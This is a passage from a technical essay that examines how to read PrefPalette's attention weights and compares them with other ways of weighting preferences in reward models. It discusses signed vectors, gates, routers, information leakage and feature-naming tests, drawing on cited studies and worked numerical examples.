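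A feature's weight also depends on which other features are on the list. In the earlier example with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, verbosity had a weight of 0.67. If the list also included "wordiness", with the same raw score of 2, each of the two would get 0.40, although the model would be no less sensitive to length. PrefPalette's list contains supportiveness, empathy, politeness and benevolence, which overlap considerably. Together, these four could receive a large share of a community's attention weight without any of them ranking near the top.

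Equal weights are also ambiguous. Nineteen features that all strongly affect the score and nineteen that barely affect it can both get 5.3% each.

Because attention weights must add up to one, some may be large without serving any purpose. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), attention sinks arise because a model has to assign all its weight even when little or none of the available information is useful. It learns to put the surplus on an item whose value is near zero. PrefPalette is in a similar position, since it has no "none of these" option and γ is the same for every comment. Stimulation, which ranks high in very different communities, could be absorbing surplus weight. Measuring the size of stimulation's values would test this hypothesis.

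### Weights that carry the preference

The examples so far have given both replies the same weights, but PrefPalette computes the weights separately for each reply, from hidden states that describe that reply. The weights can therefore contain information about which reply is better.

Suppose two features have values of 1 and −1 for every comment, so the values can't distinguish one comment from another. The attention network gives the features weights of 0.8 and 0.2 when it detects a popular kind of comment, and 0.2 and 0.8 when it detects an unpopular one. The popular comment scores 0.6 and the unpopular one −0.6. With γ at 1, the model gives the popular comment a 77% probability of being preferred, and this preference comes entirely from the change in weights. The profile averaged over the two comments is 0.5 and 0.5, which doesn't show that change.

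Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) produced this effect with real text in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*. They trained a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added the same four letters, A, B, C and D, to every review. The model's attention network read the whole review but could put weight only on these letters and the first five words. Because the letters never varied, a model that used attention to pick out informative words should have ignored them. But they got 68.3% of the weight in positive reviews and 93.5% in negative ones. Nearly all of that weight went to A in positive reviews and to B, C and D in negative ones. The attention network was already classifying the review, and its choice of letter passed the result to the rest of the model.

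*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves a related result for systems that select features instead of weighting them. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, selecting at most one feature is enough to convey the label. For example, selecting one feature can mean "yes" and selecting another can mean "no", whatever values those features have.

The classifier in Bai and colleagues' model couldn't see most of the review, so passing an answer through the attention weights was unusually useful. It would be less useful in PrefPalette, whose score has direct access to the content. The experiment shows that the effect can occur in a model of this general kind, but not that it is common in PrefPalette. To reduce the effect, Bai and colleagues propose training the rest of the model with random attention weights first, so that it can't learn a code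 from them, then freezing it and training only the attention network.

For PrefPalette itself, a simple identity separates the two sources of a contribution:

contribution = γ(average weight × difference in values + average value × difference in weights)

Both averages are over the two replies. The first part comes from a difference in the feature's value, and the second from a shift in attention. In the example with constant values, the first part is zero for both features. If the second part were usually large in PrefPalette, a profile of average weights would leave out much of what the attention network does.

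### The path around the features

The content term, w_pᵀh_content, adds to the score without passing through any named feature. If the content favours reply A by 1.5 in the first example, the total gap becomes 1.26, and the model gives A a 78% chance of being preferred even though the features together count against it. The attention weights would be the same if the content gap were zero or ten, or if γ were close to zero and the features hardly mattered.

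Researchers have studied this arrangement mainly in image classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as whiskers and a tail, and then use them to predict a label, such as "cat". *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that the concepts limit accuracy when they omit information the label depends on. Developers therefore often add a side channel, which gives the classifier more information about the image.

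*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) measures how much classifiers of bird photographs depend on information outside the concepts. It compares a model's accuracy with the accuracy of a second classifier given only the model's concept scores, and calls the difference the bypass gap. For one common design, the gap was 7.2 percentage points in one evaluation and 15.3 in another. A similar test for PrefPalette would predict votes from the nineteen ratings alone. Li and colleagues instead remove some or all of the features and keep the content, which lowers accuracy only slightly.

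Removing the content path would make the features responsible for the whole score, but it could also make the model worse. Madsen and colleagues tried something similar in a language model whose hidden state is a sum of concepts and an unexplained remainder. Without the remainder, the concepts accounted for 100% of the hidden state, but accuracy on a common-sense sentence-completion test fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. They kept the remainder and noted that the 100% was guaranteed by removing it and did not indicate a better decomposition.

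A milder option is to keep the side channel and train the model to depend on it less. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this by randomly switching off the side channel during training, so the model learns to use the concepts where it can. PrefPalette's training switches off the features instead.

If the content path has learned to account for length, verbosity's own contribution could be small even when the model's scores depend heavily on length.

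The mismatch is greater for the version that Li and colleagues intend people to deploy, which runs without the predictors and so has no feature contributions. They expect the content network to have learned from the features during training. Even if it has, the deployed model may reach the same choices in another way. Comparing the two versions' scores on the same edited comments would show whether they respond alike to a change in, say, verbosity.

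### What reporting contributions would repair

One could answer many of these objections by publishing contributions instead of weights. The model already contains the numbers needed. Contributions have a sign, and they account for the size of each value and of γ. They also remove the ambiguity between the two models with different weights but identical contributions. If the content term appears beside them, readers can see how much of the score gap the features explain.

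Averaging signed contributions across a community's comparisons can still hide a feature's influence. If sarcasm contributes 0.6 in half of the comparisons and −0.6 in the other half, the average is zero, although sarcasm matters in every one. Reporting the average absolute contribution alongside the signed average would avoid this.

Contributions also depend on where the values have their zero point, unless both comments have the same weights. In the example with constant values of 1 and −1, each feature contributes 0.6 in favour of the popular comment. If another model had the same weights but values of 6 and 4, both scores would be 5 higher, so the gap and the prediction would stay the same. But the first feature would now contribute 3.6 and the second −2.4. Analysts can deal with this by measuring all values from a stated baseline, such as the average over all features and comments.

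Contributions leave other problems unsolved. Listing the content term doesn't explain what is in it, and a model that runs without features has no feature contributions. A positive contribution from verbosity means only that the hidden state labeled "verbosity" raised A's score relative to B's. A might still be the shorter reply, because the state holds 3,200 numbers and w_p may pick up something other than length. The contribution also doesn't predict what would happen if someone made A longer, because the edit could change the values, the weights and the content term together.

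## Fixed vectors, gates and routers: other ways to weight by group

PrefPalette's weights have no sign, change from comment to comment and do not depend directly on the community. Other preference models differ on each of these points, and the differences determine what a reader can learn from the weights.

### A signed vector for each person

The simplest alternative gives each person a fixed list of weights. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compute a reply's score for person h as

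score_h = w_h1 φ₁ + w_h2 φ₂ + … + w_hd φ_d

Each φ is a feature of the prompt and reply, defined the same way for everyone, and each w is one person's weight on that feature. The weights can be negative and don't have to add up to one. If someone has a weight of 0.8 on verbosity and −1.5 on sarcasm, one more unit of verbosity raises a reply's score by 0.8 and one more unit of sarcasm lowers it by 1.5, whatever the prompt.

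The vector could also belong to a community. Because the score is linear, the members' average vector produces the average of their scores. But opposite weights cancel, so a community split evenly over humour can look like one that doesn't care about it.

Each training comparison must be labelled with an anonymous rater ID, and the network learns the features and all the raters' vectors together. For a new person, Barreto and colleagues freeze the features and fit only the vector, which is ordinary logistic regression and needs few examples. They tested this on simulated raters who liked or disliked each of thirteen measurable features, such as length or the number of adverbs. With ten comparisons from each of 500 new raters, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of their choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each rater did no better than leaving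 it unchanged, apparently because features learned without telling raters apart had missed what the raters disagreed about.

The 32 learned features have no names, and the comparisons don't determine them uniquely, because reversing the sign of a feature and of everyone's weight on it leaves every score unchanged. A positive weight on feature 7 therefore means little until someone works out what it measures. Barreto and colleagues note that developers could add handcrafted features for qualities such as safety and factuality. A signed weight on one of those would show how the model's score responds to that feature when the others stay the same.

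### Mixtures of prototypes

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, describe each person as a blend of K prototypes, which the model learns from everyone's choices. They start from the ideal point model in psychology. Replies are points in a space, each person has an ideal point, and people tend to prefer whichever reply is closer to it. A person's ideal point is

a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_Kp_K

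where the p's are the prototypes' ideal points. The weights are non-negative and add up to one. To add a new person, Chen and colleagues keep the prototypes fixed and learn only the weights.

An ideal point can represent a taste for a moderate amount of something. Someone whose ideal answer has 300 words may prefer a 250-word answer to both a 50-word and a 900-word one. A single weight on length in a linear score can't represent this preference.

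In a second version, each prototype depends on the prompt, and the model scores a reply by taking the dot product of its representation and the person's blend of prototypes. The reply's score for that person is then a weighted average of the prototypes' scores. Non-negative weights are less of a restriction here than in PrefPalette, because the prototypes themselves can have negative entries. For example, if one prototype has a weight of 1 on verbosity and −1 on sarcasm, and another has the reverse, a person who is 70% the first and 30% the second has weights of 0.4 on verbosity and −0.4 on sarcasm. Working out these weights from the 0.7 and 0.3 requires a description of the prototypes.

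### A gate over named objectives

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, made the weights depend on the prompt instead of the person. Their reward model, ArmoRM, first predicts ratings on nineteen named objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A gate then computes a softmax weight for each objective from the prompt alone. They considered fixed weights too rigid, since safety should count heavily for prompts that could lead to a dangerous answer and much less for requests for help with mathematics.

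The gate gives both replies in a comparison the same weights because they have the same prompt. An objective's contribution is therefore its weight times the difference between the two replies' scores on it. PrefPalette's attention mechanism can also favour one reply by shifting the weights between replies.

The gate's weights are still non-negative. Most of the objectives' scores were strongly correlated with verbosity, so a non-negative combination of them would inherit that bias. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective's score, chosen to make its correlation with verbosity zero on a reference dataset. Suppose the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and correctness 0.4, and the multiples are 0.5 and 0.25. The final score then includes −0.4 times the verbosity score, even though both of the gate's weights are positive and neither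 applies to verbosity.

They also give an example of the explanation they want: a reply's high score might be 40% due to its helpfulness and 60% due to its length. The gate's weights alone don't provide these shares of the score. According to *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, a single scoring direction for ArmoRM would also be misleading, because the effective direction changes with the prompt.

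### Routers over learned heads

The named objectives in ArmoRM require detailed ratings. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, avoid this by training K unlabelled scoring heads on ordinary comparisons. Each head scores replies in its own way, and a router computes a weight for each head from the prompt. The model predicts

P(A preferred to B) = π₁σ(gap₁) + π₂σ(gap₂) + … + π_Kσ(gap_K)

where π_k is the weight on head k and gap_k is that head's score for A minus its score for B. Shen and colleagues treat each head as a hidden subpopulation, and its weight as the chance that the comparison came from that subpopulation.

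Averaging probabilities can give a different answer from averaging scores. If two heads have weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and gaps of 4 and −2, the formula gives A a 46% chance of winning. The weighted average of the gaps is 0.4, which gives A a 60% chance. The two studies discussed below average probabilities when training their models but average scores to compute the final score.

Shen and colleagues add a training term that pulls the router towards equal weights, to keep any one head from dominating. In a second stage, they give the router information about the user, such as instructions or demographics, and adjust it with the Hedge algorithm. For each comparison, they multiply each head's current weight by e^(−penalty/τ), rescale the weights to add up to one, and train the router to reproduce them. If τ is 1 and two heads with equal weights have penalties of 0.2 and 1.7, their new weights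 are 0.82 and 0.18.

The table compares these models with PrefPalette.

| Model | What the weights apply to | What they depend on | Can they be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | Learned features | Person | Yes |
| PAL | Prototypes | Person | No |
| ArmoRM | Scores on named objectives | Prompt | No |
| MiCRo | Learned scoring heads | Prompt, later also user information | No |
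| PrefPalette | Hidden states for named features | Prompt and reply | No |

### What attention adds to a fixed vector

With a fixed vector, one unit of sarcasm has the same effect in every comment. But readers of r/MaliciousCompliance may enjoy sarcasm about a foolish manager and resent sarcasm aimed at the person telling the story, and a fixed weight has to average the two cases. Attention can weight sarcasm heavily in one comment and lightly in another, although the weight alone can't turn a positive effect into a negative one.

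Barreto and colleagues' method can account for context in another way, because its features depend on both the prompt and the reply. The network could therefore learn a feature that amounts to "sarcasm where it is welcome". This means attention has the clearest advantage when developers want the features to keep fixed, familiar names.

A fixed vector keeps each feature's weight the same on every prompt. A gate's weights change with the prompt, which makes them harder to summarise, and their average can hide the cases that matter. Suppose a gate gives safety a weight of 0.9 on the one prompt in ten that invites a dangerous answer, and zero on the others. The average is 0.09, which ranks safety below a feature with a constant weight of 0.1, even though safety may decide every comparison where it is relevant.

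Context-dependent weights can also be negative, for example if a gate produces them. A useful test of attention would be to fit one signed vector per community to PrefPalette's nineteen ratings, keep the content term, and compare the accuracy. If the simpler model did as well, there would be little reason to use attention weights, which are harder to interpret.

### Nearly uniform routers

A router's weights reveal little if they are nearly the same for every prompt. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the weights vary. They used data from sixteen Reddit forums, including r/AskHistorians, and sorted the forums into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction). They then trained models with five heads, without giving the models the categories. They changed only the training objective, keeping the language model, heads, router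 and data the same.

Entropy measures the spread of the weights, scaled so that 0 means all the weight is on one head and 1 means all heads have equal weight. Purity is the percentage of a head's fifty highest-weighted test examples that belong to its assigned category. Specialisation is the head's accuracy in that category minus the average accuracy of all heads in that category.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Purity (%) | Specialisation (points) |
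|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 70.7 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary router | 72.9 | 0.996 | 60.8 | −0.4 |
| MiCRo | 72.6 | 1.000 | 50.3 | 0.2 |
| Sparse router | 70.2 | 0.157 | 84.8 | 5.6 |

For five heads, weights of 0.235, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.165 have an entropy of 0.996. The ordinary router therefore weighted the heads almost equally, even without MiCRo's pull towards equal weights.

Its purity was nevertheless 60.8%. About 41% of the test examples were academic, so a head labelled "academic" would get about 41% by chance. Purity depends only on how the examples rank by weight, so tiny differences in weight can sort prompts by topic. In one run without added terms, purity reached 74.4%, but on average each head was a point less accurate in its own category than the average head. A group profile could also look sensible because of differences too small to affect the model's choices.

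The sparse router uses three extra training terms. One concentrates the weight for each prompt on a few heads, one keeps all the heads in use across prompts, and one penalises heads for having correlated score differences. Together they raised purity to 84.8% but left accuracy 2.7 points below the ordinary router's and 2.5 points below MiCRo's.

Neither concentrated weights nor high purity was enough on its own. When Wang and colleagues left out the diversity term, the router's weights were concentrated, with entropy falling to 0.09, but the heads largely agreed. Their score differences had a correlation of 0.78, and purity was only 43.2%. The highest purity in the search, 92%, came from a model that put most of its weight on a single head across all prompts.

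The sparse router also did not always favour the most accurate head. In one run, the head that received most of the weight on fiction was also the most accurate of the five on academic and professional questions, but the router gave other heads more weight on those questions. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to such mismatches.

### Changing the weights

Wang and colleagues tested whether the heads do what their weights suggest by changing the weights. They used a dataset in which the preferred reply depends on a stated criterion. For example, one reply might be preferred for clarity and the other for creativity. The prompt included the criterion during training, but for testing they removed it and tried to produce the same preference by increasing the weight on one of the model's ten heads.

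For each criterion, they chose the head whose hundred highest-weighted examples included that criterion most often. They set its weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and rescaled the others. They counted how many choices changed from wrong to right, compared with the same model without that head. The sparse router beat the strongest alternative by 4.2 percentage points on average. At a weight of 1, more than 60% of the initially wrong choices became right, and relatively few of the initially right ones became wrong.

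At a weight of 1, the model's choice is the target head's choice, so the 60% figure means the target head alone was right on more than 60% of the examples that the other nine heads together got wrong. Guessing would get half of those examples right, but it would also get half of the other examples wrong.

This is good evidence that the heads behave differently and that the router's weights help to identify what they do. But increasing the weight on a randomly chosen head also changed many preferences, so only the additional effect of choosing the right head supports its label. The intervention is also weak evidence about the effect of the weights the router normally produces, because a change from 0.2 to 1 can have a large effect even if the usual variation between 0.19 and 0.21 has almost none. Since nobody changed the replies, the experiment doesn't show how a clearer or more creative reply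 would change the score.

### Adapting to new preferences

Wang and colleagues also tested whether distinct heads make a model easier to adapt. They trained models with twenty heads on general preference data, froze the heads, and adapted only the router to seven new criteria, using fifty examples for each. The sparse model's accuracy rose by 25.81 points to 72.1%. The ordinary model, which had the same architecture and was adapted the same way, gained 9.57 points and reached 53.5%. Both started below 50% because some of the criteria run against general preferences. For instance, a single-score model chose the reply favoured by the creativity criterion only 18.5% of the time.

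The advantage varied with the setting. The gains were 36.1 and 21.5 points with a different underlying language model, and 21.8 and 16.4 points with different training data. In the latter case, the two models' final scores were within half a point of each other. Separating the heads consistently helped, but the ordinary model's heads sometimes contained almost as much useful information.

The adapted weights don't necessarily explain the improvement. When Wang and colleagues adapted the model to innovativeness, the head whose weight rose most was one they had described as handling questions with factual errors, fallacies or absurd premises. That head may well help predict which reply is more innovative, but its description doesn't explain why. They also set τ to 0.001 in the Hedge algorithm, so if two heads start with equal weights and one has a penalty 0.01 lower, its target weight is about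 22,000 times as large. The adapted weights therefore indicate which heads tended to do best, but not by how much.

### Ranking examples by contribution

A router that uses only the prompt can't show how a head judges replies. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, therefore propose CoCo, short for "contribution contrast". For head k, this is

contribution contrast = π_k × (score of A − score of B)

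Contribution contrast is the weight-times-difference formula from the previous section, with a head in place of a feature. CoCo ranks examples by the absolute value of this product, and a language model then describes what the top examples have in common. Ranking by weight alone yields descriptions of questions, such as requests for baking advice, while contribution contrast can also reveal which answers a head favours, such as blunt, sardonic humour over polite replies.

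Wang and colleagues compared three rankings on one twenty-head model trained on Reddit data. For each head's top examples, they measured how often the head and the full model preferred the same reply, and how often removing the head changed the full model's choice.

| Examples ranked by | Head and model agree (%) | Removing the head changes the choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9 | 8.3 |
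| Size of score difference | 85.6 | 7.5 |
| Contribution contrast | 93.4 | 7.9 |

Contribution contrast clearly leads on agreement, but some of that lead comes from how agreement is measured. The full model's score gap is the sum of the heads' contributions, so a head with an unusually large contribution will usually have the same sign as the total.

Removing a head is an intervention, and the routing weights did no worse on that test. Removal changes the choice only if the remaining heads together favour the other reply. Suppose one head contributes 0.5 in favour of A. If the others contribute 0.3 in total, A still wins without it. If they contribute −0.3, removing the head makes B win. The head's contribution is the same in both cases, but only the second counts as a change. A low rate of changed choices can therefore mean that the heads duplicate one another, even if each contributes a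 lot.

The differences in the last column are too small to order the rankings, because the removal results vary greatly with the setup. With CoCo, removing a head changed 0.06% of choices in a model with ten heads, 7.9% in one with twenty and 0.5% in one with thirty.

How Wang and colleagues trained the model mattered more than how they ranked the examples. For the model in the table, they applied sparsity, balance and diversity terms to the contributions. They also trained two models with these terms applied differently, and in both, ranking examples by contribution contrast did worse on removal. When the terms applied mainly to the routing weights, removing a head changed 1.28% of choices with examples ranked by weight, but only 0.16% with examples ranked by contribution contrast. When the terms applied to the score differences, the rates were 2.57% for ranking by score difference and 0.12%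 for ranking by contribution contrast.

Without any of these terms, agreement with the full model reached 99.8%, but removing a head changed only 0.02% of choices. The heads had learned nearly identical ways of scoring, so a head could agree almost perfectly with the full model even though removing it changed almost nothing.

Contribution contrast is still the better basis for describing a head, because it includes both how much the model uses the head and which reply the head favours. Five human annotators also rated CoCo's examples and descriptions highest. Those ratings measure plausibility, and Wang and colleagues present their measures as indirect evidence, not proof, that the heads match the true structure of people's preferences.

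### From scoring heads to named features

These findings suggest checking how much PrefPalette's weights vary before interpreting a profile. If the published r/humor scores are percentages, the average profile could have an entropy as high as 0.99. An average that flat could mean that the model spreads its weight evenly on every comment, or that it concentrates on different features in different comments. The second pattern appeared in one run of the sparse router, where the average entropy was 0.20 for individual prompts, but the entropy of the weights averaged over all prompts was 0.99. Li and colleagues would need to publish the entropy for individual comments as well as the profile for readers to tell which pattern PrefPalette follows.

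The evidence about duplicate heads applies less directly to PrefPalette. Unlabelled heads that learn only from votes can all learn the same thing. PrefPalette first trains its predictors on nineteen different tasks, which should make their hidden states differ, even though some of the features overlap.

For PrefPalette, CoCo's formula would also have to include the shift in weights between the two replies. A removal test would have to account for the content path, which could keep a choice the same even after an influential feature is removed.

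Neither study shows that a router learns differences between groups of people. In the sixteen-forum experiment, the categories differ in topic as well as in who votes, so the router could separate them by topic alone, for example by recognising a question about garlic or a lease. Differences in topic are easy to separate from differences between voters in a model with a signed vector for each group, because it can score the same replies with each group's weights.

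## Whether a feature means what its label says

A high attention weight on empathy is evidence about empathy only if the hidden state it multiplies represents empathy and little else. PrefPalette takes the label from the instruction given to the rewriting model. No later training step checks that the 3,200 numbers with that label still represent empathy.

### What else a hidden state can carry

An empathy predictor reads the whole comment, and it starts as a general language model whose hidden states already hold information about topic, length and tone. Training adds information about empathy but doesn't remove the rest. The penalty depends only on the difference between the predictor's ratings of two rewrites of the same comment, so anything the rewrites share, such as their topic, cancels out. Training therefore doesn't push the predictor to use topic, or to remove it from its hidden state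 or even its rating.

Suppose a predictor of warmth rates five versions of a comment about gardening from 1 for the coldest to 5 for the warmest, and five versions of a comment about a funeral from 11 to 15. It correctly ranks all twenty pairs of versions of the same comment, yet it rates the coldest funeral comment above the warmest gardening comment. A real network is unlikely to be this extreme, but no pair in its training data would correct the offset. The offset would matter when PrefPalette compares comments by different people.

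The preference model applies its own scoring vector to the hidden state instead of using the predictor's rating, so a feature's contribution to the score can also differ from what its label says. If a hidden state held just two numbers, one for empathy and one for length, the predictor could use only the first and the scoring vector only the second. The rating would then measure empathy perfectly, but the contribution labelled "empathy" would depend only on length.

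### Leakage

Researchers call this problem leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that predict named concepts and then use them to predict a label. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that leakage arises when a model passes on its concepts as continuous numbers, such as probabilities. For example, a bird classifier might give "red beak" a probability of 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another. Both values indicate a red beak, but the small difference between them also identifies the species. Margeloiu and colleagues raised a similar doubt the same year in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) cites both papers.

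Recent work defines leakage more exactly. A concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the concept's true value, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, Y is the label, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage between concepts means that two representations carry more information about each other than the true values do.

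*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computes both kinds of leakage for four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for task leakage and 0.012 for leakage between concepts. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers, scored about twice as high on both. The lowest scores, 0.002 and zero, came from a design that predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. PrefPalette's features could also have low leakage if its predictions came entirely from the content path.

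Concept embedding models are the closest parallel to PrefPalette, because both pass on a list of numbers for each feature. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that removing up to 90% of the annotated concepts from a dataset of bird photographs left such a model's accuracy essentially unchanged. The lists for the remaining concepts evidently contained the information the classifier needed, whatever their labels. Training the model harder on the concept labels didn't help, because each list then contained more information about the other concepts as well as its own.

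PrefPalette's predictors learn from rewrites before the model trains on any votes, so these results may not fully apply to it. But Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment by training the model with only some of its features. The table gives the percentage of votes the model predicted correctly without features, and the percentage points it gained from each set.

| Community | Accuracy without features (%) | Gain from nine style features | Gain from ten values | Gain from all nineteen |
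|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/humor | 87.3 | +4.5 | +1.3 | +4.1 |
| r/Conservative | 74.5 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| r/destiny2 | 71.2 | +2.1 | +2.3 | +1.7 |
| Average | 83.7 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +1.2 |

The two halves of the list share no features, yet on average they improve accuracy by almost the same amount. On r/Conservative, either half does as well as the full list. Li and colleagues infer that political communities benefit equally from style and values. The results would also look like this if most of the hidden states carried the same useful information despite their different labels. The r/humor result is evidence against that explanation, since the half that includes humour and sarcasm helps much more there. Differences of a few tenths of a point could be noise.

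*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a more direct test. It takes the concepts whose true values are least correlated with the label and trains two simple classifiers to predict the label, one from the true values and one from the model's estimates. If the model's estimates predict the label better, they are leaking. In PrefPalette, security and power on r/AskHistorians are candidates for this test because human ratings of them had almost no correlation with votes. If the hidden states for these attributes predict votes well there, they must carry something that the human ratings don't capture.

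Leakage can help a developer who only wants to predict votes, because it can supply information that the list of concepts omits. But it is a problem for someone who wants to know what a community values, because the extra information is labeled as the wrong concept.

### What the predictors' accuracy establishes

On held-out comments, the predictors' accuracy ranges from 98.4% for sarcasm to 99.8% for directness. On held-out posts, the politeness predictor reaches 100%. The security predictor gets 98.5% on comments, though security is an abstract value that few Reddit comments express openly. People would probably agree less often than that on which of two ordinary comments puts more emphasis on security.

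A likely reason for such high scores is that the same language model, Llama 3 405B, wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs. A predictor can do well by learning patterns in that model's writing, such as the phrases it often uses when asked for the highest level of empathy. The test therefore shows that the predictors have learned to recognise each feature as Llama 3 405B expresses it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly validate the features with human annotation.

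They also write that their method ensures the rewrites in a pair differ only in the chosen feature. Their published example, the reply about a common symptom at five levels of supportiveness, doesn't confirm this.

| Supportiveness | Words | Other properties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 57 | Rude, with capitals for emphasis and texting abbreviations |
| 2 | 36 | Impatient, with a rhetorical question |
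| 3 | 18 | Neutral, in plain sentences without slang |
| 4 | 24 | Friendly, with "lol" and "imo" |
| 5 (highest) | 49 | Effusive thanks, exclamation marks, direct address to the poster |

Length falls by two-thirds and then nearly returns to its original level. The middle version is the most formal. The content also changes, since the middle version doesn't mention the joke and only the top one adds that the symptom can be hard to live with.

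In this example, a predictor that always picked the shorter version as the more supportive one would be right in only six of the ten pairs. Politeness is a more serious problem because it rises almost in step with supportiveness. A predictor that had learned only politeness would rank nearly every pair correctly, so its accuracy would not reveal the mistake. Some of this overlap comes from what the words mean, since supportive comments are rarely rude, so the weights on supportiveness, politeness and empathy can't be read as three separate preferences.

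The design does control for habits the teacher brings to every rewrite, such as correcting spelling. All five versions are rewrites, so these habits affect both members of a pair and cancel out.

### Rewriting twice

RATE, the method that Reber and colleagues use to measure what reward models respond to, relies on the same kind of cancellation. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of reply y that has the feature, Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it, and R the reward model's score. If the original reply has the feature, its estimated effect is

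R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and if the original lacks the feature, the effect is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

RATE averages these differences over many replies. The original reply's own score never enters the calculation.

In the experiment with film reviews and typing errors, one review that opened with a vowel and had errors in 30% of its words scored −7.6. Its two rewrites were free of errors, and both scored −5.6. The first opened with a consonant and the second with a vowel, so comparing them gives an effect of zero for the opening vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would instead suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, because that rewrite also removed the errors.

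Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two conditions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the feature, and they must add to the score independently of the feature. The side effects then have the same average on both sides of the subtraction, so they cancel. The second condition would fail if, for example, a reward model penalised typing errors more heavily in formal replies than in casual ones.

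A further experiment used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. The length of a film review should hardly affect whether the classifier judges it positive. Reber and colleagues selected reviews so that the long ones were increasingly likely to be positive, and plain averages showed a growing effect of length. Estimates from a single rewrite stayed near zero but drifted downwards as the correlation grew. RATE's estimates stayed near zero throughout.

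The correction can change the conclusions drawn about a real model. Developers designed the reward model NCSOFT to remove an earlier model's biases, including a bias towards length. RATE suggests that NCSOFT reduced the length bias by less than plain averages imply, and that it may have begun to penalise complexity.

A second rewrite wouldn't help in the supportiveness example. Making the comment more supportive also makes it more polite, and making it less supportive makes it ruder. This side effect reverses with the direction of the rewrite, so it violates the first condition, and RATE would measure the combined effect of supportiveness and politeness. Better instructions might reduce the problem, but Reber and colleagues concede that judging the quality of the rewrites is ultimately subjective.

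### Finding features first and naming them afterwards

PrefPalette starts with named attributes and trains a predictor for each. A sparse autoencoder learns its features before anyone names them. It is a network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature, and researchers infer what it might mean from the texts that activate it.

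Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM on this principle. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active at once. To compute the score, SARM multiplies each active feature's strength by a fixed positive or negative weight and adds the results. After training, GPT-4o reads the passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Feature 58353, for instance, is named "Calculations and programming" and has a small positive weight. It responds to a chemistry calculation, advice about reusable code and an argument about a limit. Because features are named only once training is finished, training can't make a feature stop matching its name. This could happen in PrefPalette if its second stage updates the predictors.

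A feature's name is a guess based on a few examples, and it needs testing on others. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test. Their autoencoder analyses the difference between two replies and learns only 32 features per dataset. A language model proposes five names for each feature from pairs on which the feature has high values. A second model then receives a name and 300 new pairs, and judges which reply in each pair fits the name better. The name's fidelity is the correlation between these judgements and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues keep the name with the highest fidelity, and discard the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant.

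Across seven datasets, fidelity averaged 0.33, and an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed. This test is harder than the one behind the 98.4% figure, because it uses real replies that differ in many ways at once. Even so, with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a feature needs a correlation of only about 0.18 to pass, which corresponds to about 3% of its variation. Movva and colleagues treat the names as incomplete and as a starting point for looking at the data.

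They also compared the feature names with explanations that annotators had written for their choices. The autoencoder never saw these explanations. In 60.4% of 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the four active features. At least one of four randomly chosen inactive features matched in 33.3%, so much of the agreement comes from names broad enough to fit almost any explanation. When they repeated the analysis with a different text representation, most features had a close counterpart, but not all. A feature named for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act was paired with one named for brief, unspecific replies.

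On two datasets, Wang and colleagues measured fidelities of 0.20 and 0.23 for Movva and colleagues' method, 0.06 and 0.16 for SARM, and 0.36 and 0.42 for the scoring heads they described with their own method, CoCo. They ran each rival method only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but none of the methods produced labels that fit closely.

Even a name that fits doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found a real component of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to random. These scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. With tens of thousands of directions, even an arbitrary one will respond to texts that have something in common, and a language model will describe what they share.

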